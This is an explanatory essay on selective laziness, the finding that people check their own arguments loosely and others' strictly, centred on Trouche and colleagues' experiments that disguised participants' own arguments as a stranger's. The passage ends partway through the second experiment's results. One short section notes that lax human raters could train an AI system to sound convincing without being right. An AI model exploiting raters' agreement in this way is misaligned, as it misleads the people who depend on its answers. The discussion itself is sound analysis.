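# Selective laziness: why people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own

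## Producing reasons and judging them

In the psychology of reasoning, selective laziness is the claim that people check reasons loosely when they produce or agree with them, and strictly when the reasons come from someone they disagree with. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by showing people their own arguments as if they were a stranger's. More than half of those who didn't recognise the arguments as their own rejected them.

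Owen wants the weekly team meeting on Monday morning. When someone asks why, he says that people are fresh after the weekend. The reason is weak, but it doesn't occur to him to check whether people really are fresher on Mondays, or whether they would rather spend a fresh morning on something other than a meeting. Two months later, his colleague Helen gives the same reason for moving the budget review to Monday morning from Thursday, where Owen likes it. Owen immediately objects that half the team spends Monday morning clearing email and that public holidays often fall on Mondays, though both objections applied equally to his own meeting.

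The reason stayed the same, but the person giving it changed, and so did whether Owen liked its conclusion. Much of the dispute over selective laziness is about which of these two changes led him to examine the reason more carefully.

### The basic terms

Production means finding reasons for a conclusion, and evaluation means judging reasons that someone has presented. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, illustrates both with an election. Someone who looks for a reason that would get you to vote for Arturo is producing, and someone who judges whether "Arturo has good economic policies" is a good reason to vote for him is evaluating. Most thinking involves neither. A man who believes his keys are in his trousers because he remembers putting them there has not argued for that belief, even to himself. If he never considers his jacket, others might call that biased reasoning, but Mercier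 and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, would call it an absence of reasoning.

The strictest standard for judging an argument is validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) includes two arguments about cigarettes that illustrate this. The first is valid: no cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The first premise guarantees that the cheap addictive things are not cigarettes. The second argument swaps the terms in the premises but keeps the conclusion: no addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Everyone knows the conclusion is true, but it does not follow from these premises. If some cigarettes were cheap but expensive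 cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

Someone who accepts the second argument anyway, because there are addictive things besides cigarettes, shows belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Belief bias can also lead people to reject a valid argument. The second pair of premises does imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, but a reader may reject that argument because the conclusion sounds absurd. Evans and colleagues found substantial belief bias in students.

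Validity is a strict standard for conversation. Mercier points out that this argument is invalid: if there is a lion, there are lion tracks; there are lion tracks; so there is a lion. Yet by common sense there is nothing wrong with it. Owen's remark about Mondays is not valid either, and nobody would expect it to be. Outside logic puzzles, evaluating an argument mostly means judging how strongly the reason supports the conclusion. Experimenters still use logic puzzles because they know which of the arguments should be rejected.

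Myside bias means favouring one's existing view when searching for, producing or judging arguments. Many psychologists use "confirmation bias" to mean much the same thing. In one experiment that Mercier describes, participants guessed which of two paintings other people would prefer, and could then choose reviews to read by their titles. They tended to choose reviews whose titles suggested support for the painting they had picked. Unlike myside bias, belief bias can arise when the reader has no side to defend, as long as the conclusion strikes them as true or false. In practice, the two often occur together. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) concludes from a range of studies that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with their intelligence.

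In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks that protect people from being misinformed by others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also loosely monitor everyone's path, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, as long as the trust is not blind.

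Some of these checks concern whether the speaker is competent and means well. You might trust Joan about Japanese prints in general but trust her less when she has one to sell. Other checks concern the content. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you must doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people come across such clashes in the ordinary course of understanding what someone has said, and that the clash triggers a closer check. If they are right, a statement that fits what the listener already believes will not trigger one.

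### The argumentative theory and its two predictions

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning proposes that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others: to convince them and to judge what they say. The more common view, which they trace back to Descartes and the Greeks, is that reasoning helps individuals improve their own beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber argue that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit, so listeners need to guard against being misled. But a vigilant listener also rejects true messages from people she has no particular cause to trust. Giving her a reason can persuade her when the speaker's word alone would not. Suppose Sarah plans to take subway line A. If Martin merely tells her to take line B, she may ignore him, but if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans.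 Mercier and Sperber do not deny that reasoning has other uses. They compare it to human feet, which can run but are better shaped for walking. They take that shape as strong evidence that feet are mainly for walking, and they make the same kind of claim about reasoning and argument.

Two predictions follow. The first is that people will produce biased arguments and put little effort into them. Bias is expected because a speaker who wants to convince you gains nothing by supplying arguments for your side. To explain the lack of effort, Mercier returns to Sarah and Martin, who are now choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin argues for Brooklyn by saying that his commute would be shorter. Sarah could answer that hers would be longer, that she has put up with the longest commute for years, or that the new one would fall at rush hour. Martin could prepare a reply to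 each objection in advance, but it is easier to wait and answer the one she raises. If she says that her commute would be longer, he can point out that she goes in only twice a week. On this account, there is no point in refining a first argument that the listener may well accept as it stands.

The second prediction is that people will evaluate other people's arguments carefully, especially those that challenge their views. Listeners who accepted every argument could be persuaded of anything by persistent talkers, but they would gain nothing from listening if they rejected them all. Mercier therefore expects evaluators to be demanding and objective, so that poor arguments rarely sway them but they can recognise strong ones, even those that contradict their views.

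Strictness in judging arguments is easily mistaken for discrimination. Strictness is how many arguments a judge rejects overall, while discrimination is how well the judge separates arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones. Suppose a reader sees ten arguments for right answers and ten for wrong ones, and rejects eight of each. She shows no discrimination, because she rejects both kinds at the same rate. A second reader rejects two of the arguments for right answers and eight of those for wrong ones. He is less strict, with ten rejections to her sixteen, but he discriminates much better. The argumentative theory requires both strictness and discrimination to increase when people turn from their own arguments to an opponent's, since a rise in strictness alone would also fit a theory that people are stubborn.

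The argumentative theory implies that Owen is perfectly able to judge reasons carefully, and does so when he has something to guard against. A simpler view is that people are just lazy reasoners. Trouche and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that System 2, his term for slow and deliberate thinking, is "sometimes busy, and often lazy". But if laziness were the full explanation, Owen should have accepted Helen's reason as easily as he accepted his own.

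Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that readers may take theirs for a "just so story". They reply that the function of reasoning should be evident in how people reason today, and that the theory is false if experimenters fail to find the expected effects or find that they fit some other function better. This is a fair test, but passing it proves less than one might hope. Mercier and Sperber grant that skill in argument is compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is for. Research on belief bias had also documented people's lax treatment of agreeable conclusions decades before their theory appeared. One can therefore accept that people are selectively lazy without being persuaded by this explanation of how they became so.

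### Does the source matter, or the conclusion?

People tend to conflate two claims when they discuss this subject. The source claim is that people judge an argument less strictly because it is their own rather than someone else's. The agreement claim is that they judge it less strictly because they accept its conclusion. Most people would summarise the research as "people are more critical of others' arguments than of their own", which sounds like the source claim. But Trouche and colleagues give the agreement claim as the "more general" form. When people produce an argument for their view, they already agree with its conclusion, so under the agreement claim their laxness in producing it is one case of laxness towards any argument they agree with, including an ally's.

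We can't distinguish between the claims in ordinary disputes, because people agree with their own arguments and disagree with the other side's. We can do so only in two less common situations.

| The argument in front of Owen | Source claim | Agreement claim |
|---|---|---|
| His own, for a conclusion he holds | Loose check | Loose check |
| Helen's, for a conclusion he rejects | Strict check | Strict check |
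| Helen's, for a conclusion he holds | Strict check | Loose check |
| His own, for a conclusion he has since dropped | Loose check | Strict check |

Suppose that Helen had backed Owen's Monday meeting and had offered the line about fresh minds herself. Owen would have looked for flaws in it if the source claim is right, and accepted it if the agreement claim is right. Acceptance seems much more likely. Research on groups points the same way. Mercier notes that when people who agree exchange arguments anyway, they tend to examine the arguments poorly, and the group sometimes ends up holding its opinion more strongly than before. The content checks in epistemic vigilance would explain this, since an ally's argument contradicts nothing the listener believes.

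That is evidence that agreement matters, but ownership may matter too. People may judge an ally's argument leniently and their own more leniently still. The disguise that Trouche and colleagues used cannot separate the two effects by itself, because it presented participants' arguments as a stranger's and also attributed a different answer to the participants.

Whether an argument comes from someone I trust is a separate question from whether it is mine or yours, though both concern its source. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, predict that trust should make little difference to how people judge an argument, because a mathematical proof convinces a competent audience just as well when a scoundrel presents it. They mention a test in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their judgments.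 They call the results preliminary. They also concede that a speaker's standing should influence how much effort listeners put into understanding the reasons, and that the verdict should be the same only for a given amount of effort. Since laziness is a matter of effort, trust could still make a considerable difference to how people judge arguments.

### What a rater does

The same question arises in training AI systems. In the simplest arrangement, a rater reads two answers that a system has given to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these marks to train the system to give the kind of answer raters prefer. If raters let weak arguments pass, the training rewards those arguments, and the system can learn to sound convincing without being right. If the source claim is correct, this is somewhat less of a concern, because raters did not write the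 answers and so should judge them strictly. If the agreement claim is correct, raters will be strict only with answers that contradict what they already think, and a wrong answer they agree with will pass the same loose check they give their own arguments.

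## Why people settle for weak reasons of their own

Owen gave his team one reason, that people are fresh on Mondays, and stopped. Most people do much the same when psychologists ask them to argue for a view, even when they have plenty of time and are told to be thorough.

### How weak the reasons are

In the early 1980s David Perkins, an education researcher at Harvard, collected arguments from people at every stage from the first year of high school to the fourth year of graduate school. He chose current issues that anyone could argue at length on both sides from common knowledge, and he avoided the word "argument" in case it made people defensive. Perkins (2019) reports in *Learning to reason* that the answers were still short and mostly ignored the other side. Schooling hardly helped, since students gained only about a tenth of a line of argument per year. People also overlooked well-known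 counterexamples to their general claims.

Perkins later gave 20 high school students fifteen minutes to list their thoughts on either school funding or a freeze on nuclear weapons. He told them to demonstrate good thinking about the issue rather than try to persuade anyone. On average, they came up with 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. They used only about ten of the fifteen minutes on average, and all but one said they had had enough time. Across his experiments, Perkins found that people without guidance typically ran out of ideas within about five minutes.

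A short list of reasons could still be a good one. Perkins's judges also rated the quality of the arguments and tended to rate longer lists higher, but this is only a rough check. Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, came closer to testing whether people's reasons were good. She asked 160 people aged 14 to 69 what causes unemployment, failure in school, and prisoners' return to crime. After they named a cause, she asked how they knew and what evidence they would use to convince someone else.

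Kuhn published the results in 1991, and Baron (1992) reviewed them in *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*. Nearly everyone had a theory, but many had trouble supporting it. Suppose someone thinks prisoners reoffend because they can't find work. Figures showing that those who find jobs reoffend less often would be what Kuhn calls genuine evidence. A story about a man who leaves prison, gets turned down for every job and goes back to stealing would be "pseudoevidence", because it illustrates the theory without giving any reason to think it is correct. Kuhn also asked for alternative theories, counterarguments and rebuttals, and about half of the answers to each task succeeded. People's confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence, and most believed that what they had offered proved their theory.

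People were better at rebutting a rival theory than at arguing against their own. They didn't notice that some of their rebuttals would have worked just as well against their own theory. For example, someone who blames crime on unemployment might dismiss the theory that broken homes cause it by saying that plenty of people from broken homes never commit a crime, but the same is true of plenty of unemployed people.

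Kuhn's scoring may have been too harsh. Baron points out that an account of how a cause works can be real evidence. If living tissue contained nothing that responds to magnets, it would be much harder to believe that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, even if the statistics suggested a link. He also notes that Kuhn more or less forced people to take a position before asking how they knew it was true. He doubts this mattered much, because most of them had confident views before the interview.

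### How a weak reason survives

People often think of an answer before they have done any reasoning. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The right answer is five cents. Checking the first answer takes only one or two additions, yet Mercier notes that most people who try the puzzle alone get it wrong.

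Psychologists use two-response experiments to find out why people don't check. In the version that Bago and De Neys described in 2016, participants answer at once and then get extra time before giving a final answer, so the experimenter can see what reflection changes. Many of these experiments also ask participants how right their first answer feels, as Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook did in 2011. According to *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, this research showed that how easily an answer comes to mind affects how right it feels, and therefore how much people feel they need to think further. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) found that the speed of the first answer predicted how right it felt, both for if-then inferences and for problems about how common something is in a population.

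Ease is a poor guide to correctness, as the ten-cent answer shows. In one puzzle, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule happens to mention a card, they pick it faster, feel surer about it, and spend less time reconsidering it. The feeling of rightness is still somewhat informative, because it is weaker on problems where the tempting answer conflicts with the logical one. But when an answer feels right, people have little reason to spend extra time on it. In a 2017 interview with The Monkey Cage, *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong*, Mercier says that reasoning rarely helps people who start from a wrong intuition.

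People who do go on thinking mostly look for support for what they already believe. Mercier describes how participants who think the ball costs ten cents find arguments for that answer and don't check that the arguments are sound. *How reasoning works*, a web page on Mercier's research, compares the search for reasons to looking around for an improvised tool. The comparison suggests that people stop at the first reason that seems good enough, just as someone who wants to prop open a door takes the first thing that is heavy enough.

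A reason can be true and relevant but still not good enough. Suppose Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at Henry, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Peter, who is married, is looking at her. In slides for a talk, Mercier explains that people who answer "we can't tell" reason that nobody has told us whether Linda is married. This is true and seems to settle the matter, so people who stop there never try the two cases.

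Mercier notes, however, that people sometimes give up a belief when they can't find a good enough reason for it. When their intuitions conflict, they look for reasons on each side and tend to choose the side for which reasons come more easily. This can lead to poor choices. Participants in consumer experiments find it hard to justify choosing a device with fewer features at the same price, so they often choose a more complicated one that they will enjoy less.

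### Effort, skill or efficiency

Psychologists disagree about why people stop checking their own reasons so early. One explanation, Kahneman's "lazy System 2", is that checking takes effort and people save effort where they can. If this is correct, people can find better reasons, and we would expect them to do so when someone presses them or when they care about the outcome.

Another explanation is that people don't know how to do better. In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's theory, Harrell argues that people without specific training are generally poor at all three skills. If so, training should improve their reasons a lot, while pressing them for better ones should help little. They should also judge arguments about as badly as they produce them, so this explanation is the hardest to reconcile with selective laziness.

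Mercier argues that people settle for weak reasons because it is efficient to start with one that is easy to think of and improve it only where the listener objects. If he is right, people's arguments should improve as objections arrive, and people who produce weak arguments should still be good at judging other people's.

Perkins tested whether people were already near the limit of their ability. After his 20 students had listed their thoughts, an interviewer used general questions to press them for more arguments on both sides, without giving them any ideas about the issue itself. The students added an average of 3.8 arguments for their own side, which doubled their total, and 4.9 for the other side, where they had started with 0.7. They could not have done this if they had lacked the knowledge. Even so, 17 of the 20 kept their original position.

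But the interviewer did more than demand effort. In a separate experiment, Perkins simply told 20 students to give as many reasons as they could on both sides. Their arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0, a much smaller gain than the interviewer achieved, and their arguments for their own side fell slightly. Some of these students may have had to rush, but the difference is large. Knowing what to ask oneself seems to be a skill that many people either lack or don't use. Perkins also found that people can learn it. A four-week course in which high school students practised arguing against their own position nearly doubled the number of opposing arguments they gave, whereas a year of law school made no significant difference.

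Kuhn's interviews also suggest that skill matters, because she asked directly for evidence and counterarguments and half of the answers still failed. Five graduate students in philosophy succeeded on every question, though they may have been good at this before they studied philosophy. Intelligence does not seem to be the missing skill. In two of the three groups that Perkins examined, people who scored higher on a short IQ test gave more arguments for their own side, but they did not give significantly more for the other side in any of the three.

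Perkins also asked his students to pick the two strongest arguments on each side. On average, 1.55 of their two picks for the opposing side were arguments they had found with the interviewer's help, compared with only 0.38 for their own side. By the students' own judgement, the good arguments they had missed were mostly against their position, and searching longer for support had turned up little that was better than what they started with. Stopping early is therefore fairly sensible for someone who only wants support.

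### When nobody objects

Mercier's explanation depends on someone being there to object. People can get by with a weak reason in a meeting, where a colleague may tell them what is wrong with it. If they decide alone, or write a memo that nobody answers, the weakness will remain. Someone who deliberately opened with arguments that took little effort would therefore take more care when they didn't expect a reply.

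Most of Perkins's participants did not take more care. They wrote alone, with as much paper as they wanted and instructions to put down every point they thought of, and their arguments were still thin. But Mercier doesn't need to claim that the strategy is deliberate. He thinks reasoning evolved for conversation, and that people who reason alone can pile up poorly examined arguments for their opinion until they become overconfident or more extreme. This reply is coherent, but his explanation and the saved-effort explanation both predict thin arguments when people are alone, so we can't use studies of lone reasoners to decide between them. The evidence has to come from what people do once someone objects, which is why group discussion matters so much to his case.

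People do think more carefully about some of their own decisions. Perkins recruited 39 adults who were making a major decision about something like work, health or marriage, and asked them to write about both that decision and the nuclear freeze. They gave an average of 4.7 arguments for the side they favoured and 4.0 for the other side on their own decision, compared with 2.5 and 1.4 on the freeze. They said they had spent an average of 125 hours thinking about the decision and 10.5 hours thinking about the freeze.

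The saved-effort explanation predicts this result, since people had much more to lose by getting the decision wrong. But the result could have other causes. Some of those 125 hours may have gone into conversations with friends who raised objections. Perkins had also looked for people who were finding their decision difficult, so they were likely to see both sides of it anyway. He warns that many people may make important decisions in a one-sided way without ever finding them difficult.

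Baron argued in 1992 that experiments on people reasoning alone may exaggerate how badly people reason, because in a real argument the other person often supplies the alternatives and counterarguments that the speaker missed. This supports Mercier's view. But Baron adds that people also write arguments for absent readers, and he thinks Kuhn's results may be most relevant to those. A lawyer writing a brief, for example, can't wait to hear the judge's objections and then fix only those.

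Mercier replies that anticipating objections is harder than it looks in hindsight, because most arguments are open to so many. Perkins's students each found about five more opposing arguments once an interviewer had led them to look, so finding some objections is not very hard. Finding the ones a particular opponent would raise may still be hard, but Perkins did not test that.

### Do people overrate what they came up with?

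People might also settle for weak reasons because their own ideas seem better to them than they are. The central idea of research on self-persuasion is that people are more convinced by reasons they come up with than by reasons someone else gives them.

In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) compared giving people arguments with asking them for their own. They ran the study at Apenheul, a Dutch zoo where squirrel monkeys roam among the visitors, who are not allowed to lure them. On some mornings the researchers put up signs with three arguments for the rule, written after consulting the zoo's experts. On others they put up a sign that asked visitors why they should not lure the monkeys. Observers dressed as visitors watched 2,264 people. With neither kind of sign, 17% of visitors broke the rule. With either the arguments or the question alone, 7%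 did, and with both, 11% did.

The researchers also asked 350 visitors to rate the importance of the rule on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.63 without the signs, 5.85 with the arguments and 6.05 with the question. Only the question raised the rating significantly above the average without signs, but the ratings for the question and the arguments did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore suggests that a quick reason of one's own can be about as persuasive as one that experts helped to write, but not that it is more persuasive. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because the observers couldn't know whether the visitors who passed the question had thought of an answer.

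Rodriguez and Oppenheimer (2025), in *Side effects may include*, studied a failure closer to Owen's. They showed 95 people six policies, such as paying teachers a bonus when their students' test scores rise, and asked how effective each would be. The participants then listed two good and two bad consequences of each policy and rated it again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People came up with the bad consequences themselves, so they could have considered them the first time. Participants who scored higher on a standard test of the tendency to deliberate were no less likely to overlook them. In a later experiment, ratings did not fall significantly when people simply rated a policy twice, or when they thought between ratings about how to implement it.

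The first experiment also asked participants to propose their own way to stop someone stealing office supplies. Ratings of these solutions fell by 0.35, more than for any of the six policies. This is weak evidence that people are especially likely to overlook the side effects of their own ideas, because the comparison rests on a single problem and the researchers had written all the other policies.

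Rodriguez and Oppenheimer therefore ran a better comparison. They had 181 people propose and rate solutions to five problems, then had 113 other people rate some of these solutions. Across the 434 matched solutions, ratings fell by 0.20 among the people who had proposed them and by 0.28 among the others, a difference that was not significant. For office supplies, the original result reversed. Ratings fell by 0.20 when people rated their own solutions and by 0.47 when other people rated the same ones.

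The second group did not spot more of the side effects before being asked about them, as they should have if people simply examined other people's ideas more carefully than their own. But they also had no particular reason to disagree with the solutions they read. If disagreement is what prompts closer scrutiny, we wouldn't expect them to look harder. The result therefore counts against the claim that people are stricter with an idea because it is someone else's, more than against selective laziness in general.

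People rated their own solutions higher than other people did. When the problem was a teenager who had stopped doing homework, they gave their own solutions an average of 3.85, while other people gave the same solutions 3.14. The gap was just as wide after both groups had listed the consequences. This may be favouritism towards one's own ideas, but people also tend to propose the kind of solution they already believe in. A parent who thinks rewards work will suggest a reward, and would probably rate it highly if a neighbour had suggested it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show people their own ideas as if they were someone else's, as Trouche and colleagues did with arguments.

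## The experiments that disguised people's own arguments

Trouche and colleagues had to mislead people about answers they had given only minutes earlier in order to present their own arguments to them as a stranger's. Two members of the team, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, had used similar deceptions on participants for a decade. They study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has secretly replaced their recorded choice or answer, and often defend the replacement.

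### Swapped photographs and a reversed survey

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even people with unlimited time to compare two faces that looked quite different noticed no more than 27%.

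People who missed a swap went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons can't have been the original ones, such as liking dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Other reasons still described the face they had really chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photo looked solemn. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones participants gave for their real choices.

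People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, uncovering a version in which some statements had the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should.

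The experimenters then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal as their own view. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their real answer at least once. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the extreme ends of the scale. Those who noticed assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost never suspected a trick.

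In both studies, people who accepted a false record of their answer defended it. Trouche and colleagues instead used a false record to get people to judge their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Earlier evidence for selective laziness came from comparing studies of how people produce arguments with separate studies of how they evaluate them. The arguments in those studies differed in quality, so people might have been stricter when evaluating arguments simply because those arguments were worse. Having the same person write an argument and later judge it removes this problem.

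The experimenters had to convince participants both that their own argument was a stranger's and that they had chosen a different answer. The second deception was meant to make them disagree with the argument's conclusion. A participant who remembered choosing the answer it supported would agree with it, and selective laziness predicts that she would then accept the argument without much scrutiny.

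### A manipulated trial

The participants worked on syllogisms with an unstated premise. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes one in the NHPR article *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning*. A fruit and vegetable shop sells apples among other things, and none of the apples are organic. Participants had to say what follows for sure. The unstated premise is that apples are fruits, so some of the shop's fruits are not organic. It does not follow that none of its fruits are organic, because it might sell organic pears.

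Suppose Owen takes part. He picks "none of the fruits are organic" from five possible answers. Asked to explain, he writes that a shop with organic fruit would surely have organic apples. He then does the same for four more problems.

Owen now reads that he will see all five problems again, each with a different participant's answer and explanation, and that he can change his own answer. For the first three problems, the screen shows his real answer next to someone else's. The experimenters invented these other participants, wrote their arguments, and showed the same ones to everybody.

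The fourth problem is the manipulated trial. The layout is the same, but the screen shows "some of the fruits are not organic" as Owen's earlier answer. His real answer, "none of the fruits are organic", appears as another participant's, along with his explanation that a shop with organic fruit would surely have organic apples. If Owen doesn't notice the switch, he will believe he is reading a stranger's argument against his view. He may object that apples tell us nothing about pears and keep the answer shown as his. He would then have rejected his own argument and ended up with the right answer. If the argument persuades him, he goes back to his original wrong answer.

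The experimenters gave each participant a different answer as if it were their own. Participants who had been wrong, like Owen, saw the valid answer, and those who had been right saw the most common invalid one. If Helen had correctly answered that some of the fruits are not organic, she would have seen a wrong answer under her name and her own sound argument under a stranger's. It would be best for her to accept that argument and for Owen to reject his.

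This rule let the experiment measure discrimination as well as strictness. It also meant that the "other participant" always disagreed with the answer on the screen, on the ordinary trials as well as the manipulated one, so nobody in these experiments judged an argument from a stranger who agreed with them.

### The first experiment

Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The experiment took about ten minutes and paid $0.70. Half of the participants saw the trick with one syllogism and half with another, so that the result would not depend on a single problem. The team had first recruited 160 people, expecting few to notice the trick. More did, so they added another 77.

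At the end, the experimenters asked participants what they thought of the experiment, and then whether anything had seemed strange. They then described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it, and 53% said they had.

The 53% and the 13% in the photograph study measure different things. The 13% is the share of swaps that people remarked on as they happened, while the 53% is the share of people who said they had noticed once they knew what the trick was. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, obtained both kinds of figure from the same participants. They ran a computer version of the photograph study with 32 people in Singapore, who remarked on 17% of the swaps at the time. Later, the researchers told them that the computer had swapped some faces for one group of participants but not for another,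 and asked which group they thought they had been in. 81% said the group with the swaps, but the researchers could not tell how many of them were guessing.

Some of the 53% were probably guessing too. Only 32% of them could say which of the five problems the experimenters had altered, and someone who picked one at random would be right 20% of the time. Even so, Trouche and colleagues believed everyone who claimed to have noticed, and based their main results on the Non-Detectors, the participants who said they had not. This cautious choice probably excluded some people whom the trick had fooled, but people who had seen through it had little reason to deny it.

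Three more people picked a wrong answer other than the two on the screen, and the team excluded them because their choice was hard to interpret. They hadn't accepted the argument they read either, so excluding them could only have lowered the rejection rate.

This left 108 Non-Detectors, and 60 of them (56%) rejected their own argument. They rejected 42 of the 64 arguments for invalid answers (66%) and 18 of the 44 arguments for the valid answer (41%). If people were equally likely to reject both kinds of argument, a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

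The number of right answers also rose, from 44 of the 108 when people wrote their arguments to 68 after they had judged them. Trouche and colleagues report this as a rise from 41% to 62%. This net rise came from the 42 people who rejected a bad argument and gained a right answer, minus the 18 who rejected a good one and ended up with a wrong answer they had never chosen.

These figures show that participants as a group distinguished their own good arguments from their bad ones, but not whether any individual did, because each participant judged only one disguised argument. Using the trick only once has an advantage because, as Johansson and colleagues point out, people who notice one swap become suspicious and watch for others. Taya and colleagues found that people who had noticed a swap were much more likely to notice later ones.

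The Non-Detectors had been less accurate than the participants as a whole. Only 41% of them had answered the problem correctly, compared with 60% of all participants on one of the two syllogisms and 46% on the other. This was because people who had answered correctly were more likely to say they had noticed the trick (64%) than people who had got it wrong (41%). Some Non-Detectors may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

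Inattention cannot explain the whole result, because people who clicked at random would have rejected good and bad arguments about equally often. The four ordinary trials are also somewhat reassuring, because both the Non-Detectors and the people who said they had noticed gave more right answers after reading the opposing arguments. On most of these problems, both groups also rejected arguments for invalid answers more often than arguments for valid ones. But the experimenters had written those arguments, so the ordinary trials don't show how the more successful half of the participants would have judged their own.

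### Why the experiment needed another phase

The first experiment measured how people judged their own arguments when these were disguised as someone else's, but not how critically they had judged them while writing. Selective laziness is a claim about the difference between the two.

The answers people gave when they wrote their arguments don't show whether they checked their reasoning. Someone who answered correctly may have considered a wrong answer, found no good argument for it, and dropped it. Or the right answer may have come to mind at once, and the written argument may have added nothing. People also saw each problem twice, so they might have done better the second time just from practice.

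Trouche and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 174 people and added a phase at the start. Participants first gave a "fast, intuitive answer" to each of the five problems. They then saw the problems again with a reminder of their quick answers, and wrote an argument for each, changing their answer if they wished. The judging phase then followed as before, with one manipulated trial. This time the experimenters used only one of the two syllogisms for that trial, because the choice had made no interesting difference.

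The extra phase made it possible to see how writing an argument affects people's answers. No sound argument exists for an invalid answer, so people who examine their arguments as they write should often give up invalid answers and mostly keep valid ones. People who don't examine their arguments should give up both at about the same rate.

Participants gave up valid and invalid answers at about the same rate. Of those with a valid quick answer, 13% changed it while writing, compared with 17% of those with an invalid one, and the difference was not significant. The Non-Detectors changed their answers a little more often on the problem that the experimenters would later disguise, but they were no better at telling valid answers from invalid ones. They changed 24% of their valid answers and 20% of their invalid ones.

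The paper gives two figures for how often participants rejected their own invalid answers. The results section gives 17%, but in the discussion Trouche and colleagues write that it was only 5%, and they don't explain the difference. The figures for the Non-Detectors suggest a possible reason. Of the 86 Non-Detectors, 40 must have started with an invalid answer, and eight of them changed it. Given how many people had the right answer afterwards, only two of the eight can have switched to it, while the other six switched to another wrong answer. Two out of 40 is 5%, so the 5% may count only the people who corrected their mistake. The 17% is the better figure to compare with the 13%, since both count every change of answer. By either figure, few people discovered they were wrong by writing an argument.

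It may even have done some harm, since the share of Non-Detectors with the right answer fell from 53% to 43% while they were writing. Practice is also unlikely to explain the improvement in the first experiment, because here people did no better when they saw the problems a second time.

### The second experiment's results

This time 46% of participants said they had noticed the trick, and 40% of those could identify the altered problem. To test whether people were keeping quiet for fear of losing their pay, the experimenters told half of the participants, before asking, that they would receive the money whatever they answered. In this half, 48% said they had noticed, which was not significantly different from 44% of the others. As before, people who had answered correctly were more likely to say they had noticed (61% versus 30%). The team left out eight people who had chosen an answer that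 was neither of the two on the screen.

The remaining 86 Non-Detectors rejected their own arguments 58% of the time. They rejected 34 of 49 arguments for invalid answers (69%) and 16 of 37 for the valid one (43%). All three rates are within three percentage points of those in the first experiment. The groups are small, especially the 37 people who had been right, so the agreement between the two experiments is more convincing than either result alone. After the judging phase, 64% of the Non-Detectors had the right answer, up from 43% when they finished writing.

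The second experiment also allows a direct comparison between writing an argument and judging it. The table shows the share of Non-Detectors who gave up their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Answer was valid | Answer was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for it | 24% | 20% |
| Judging that argument as a stranger's | 43% | 69% |

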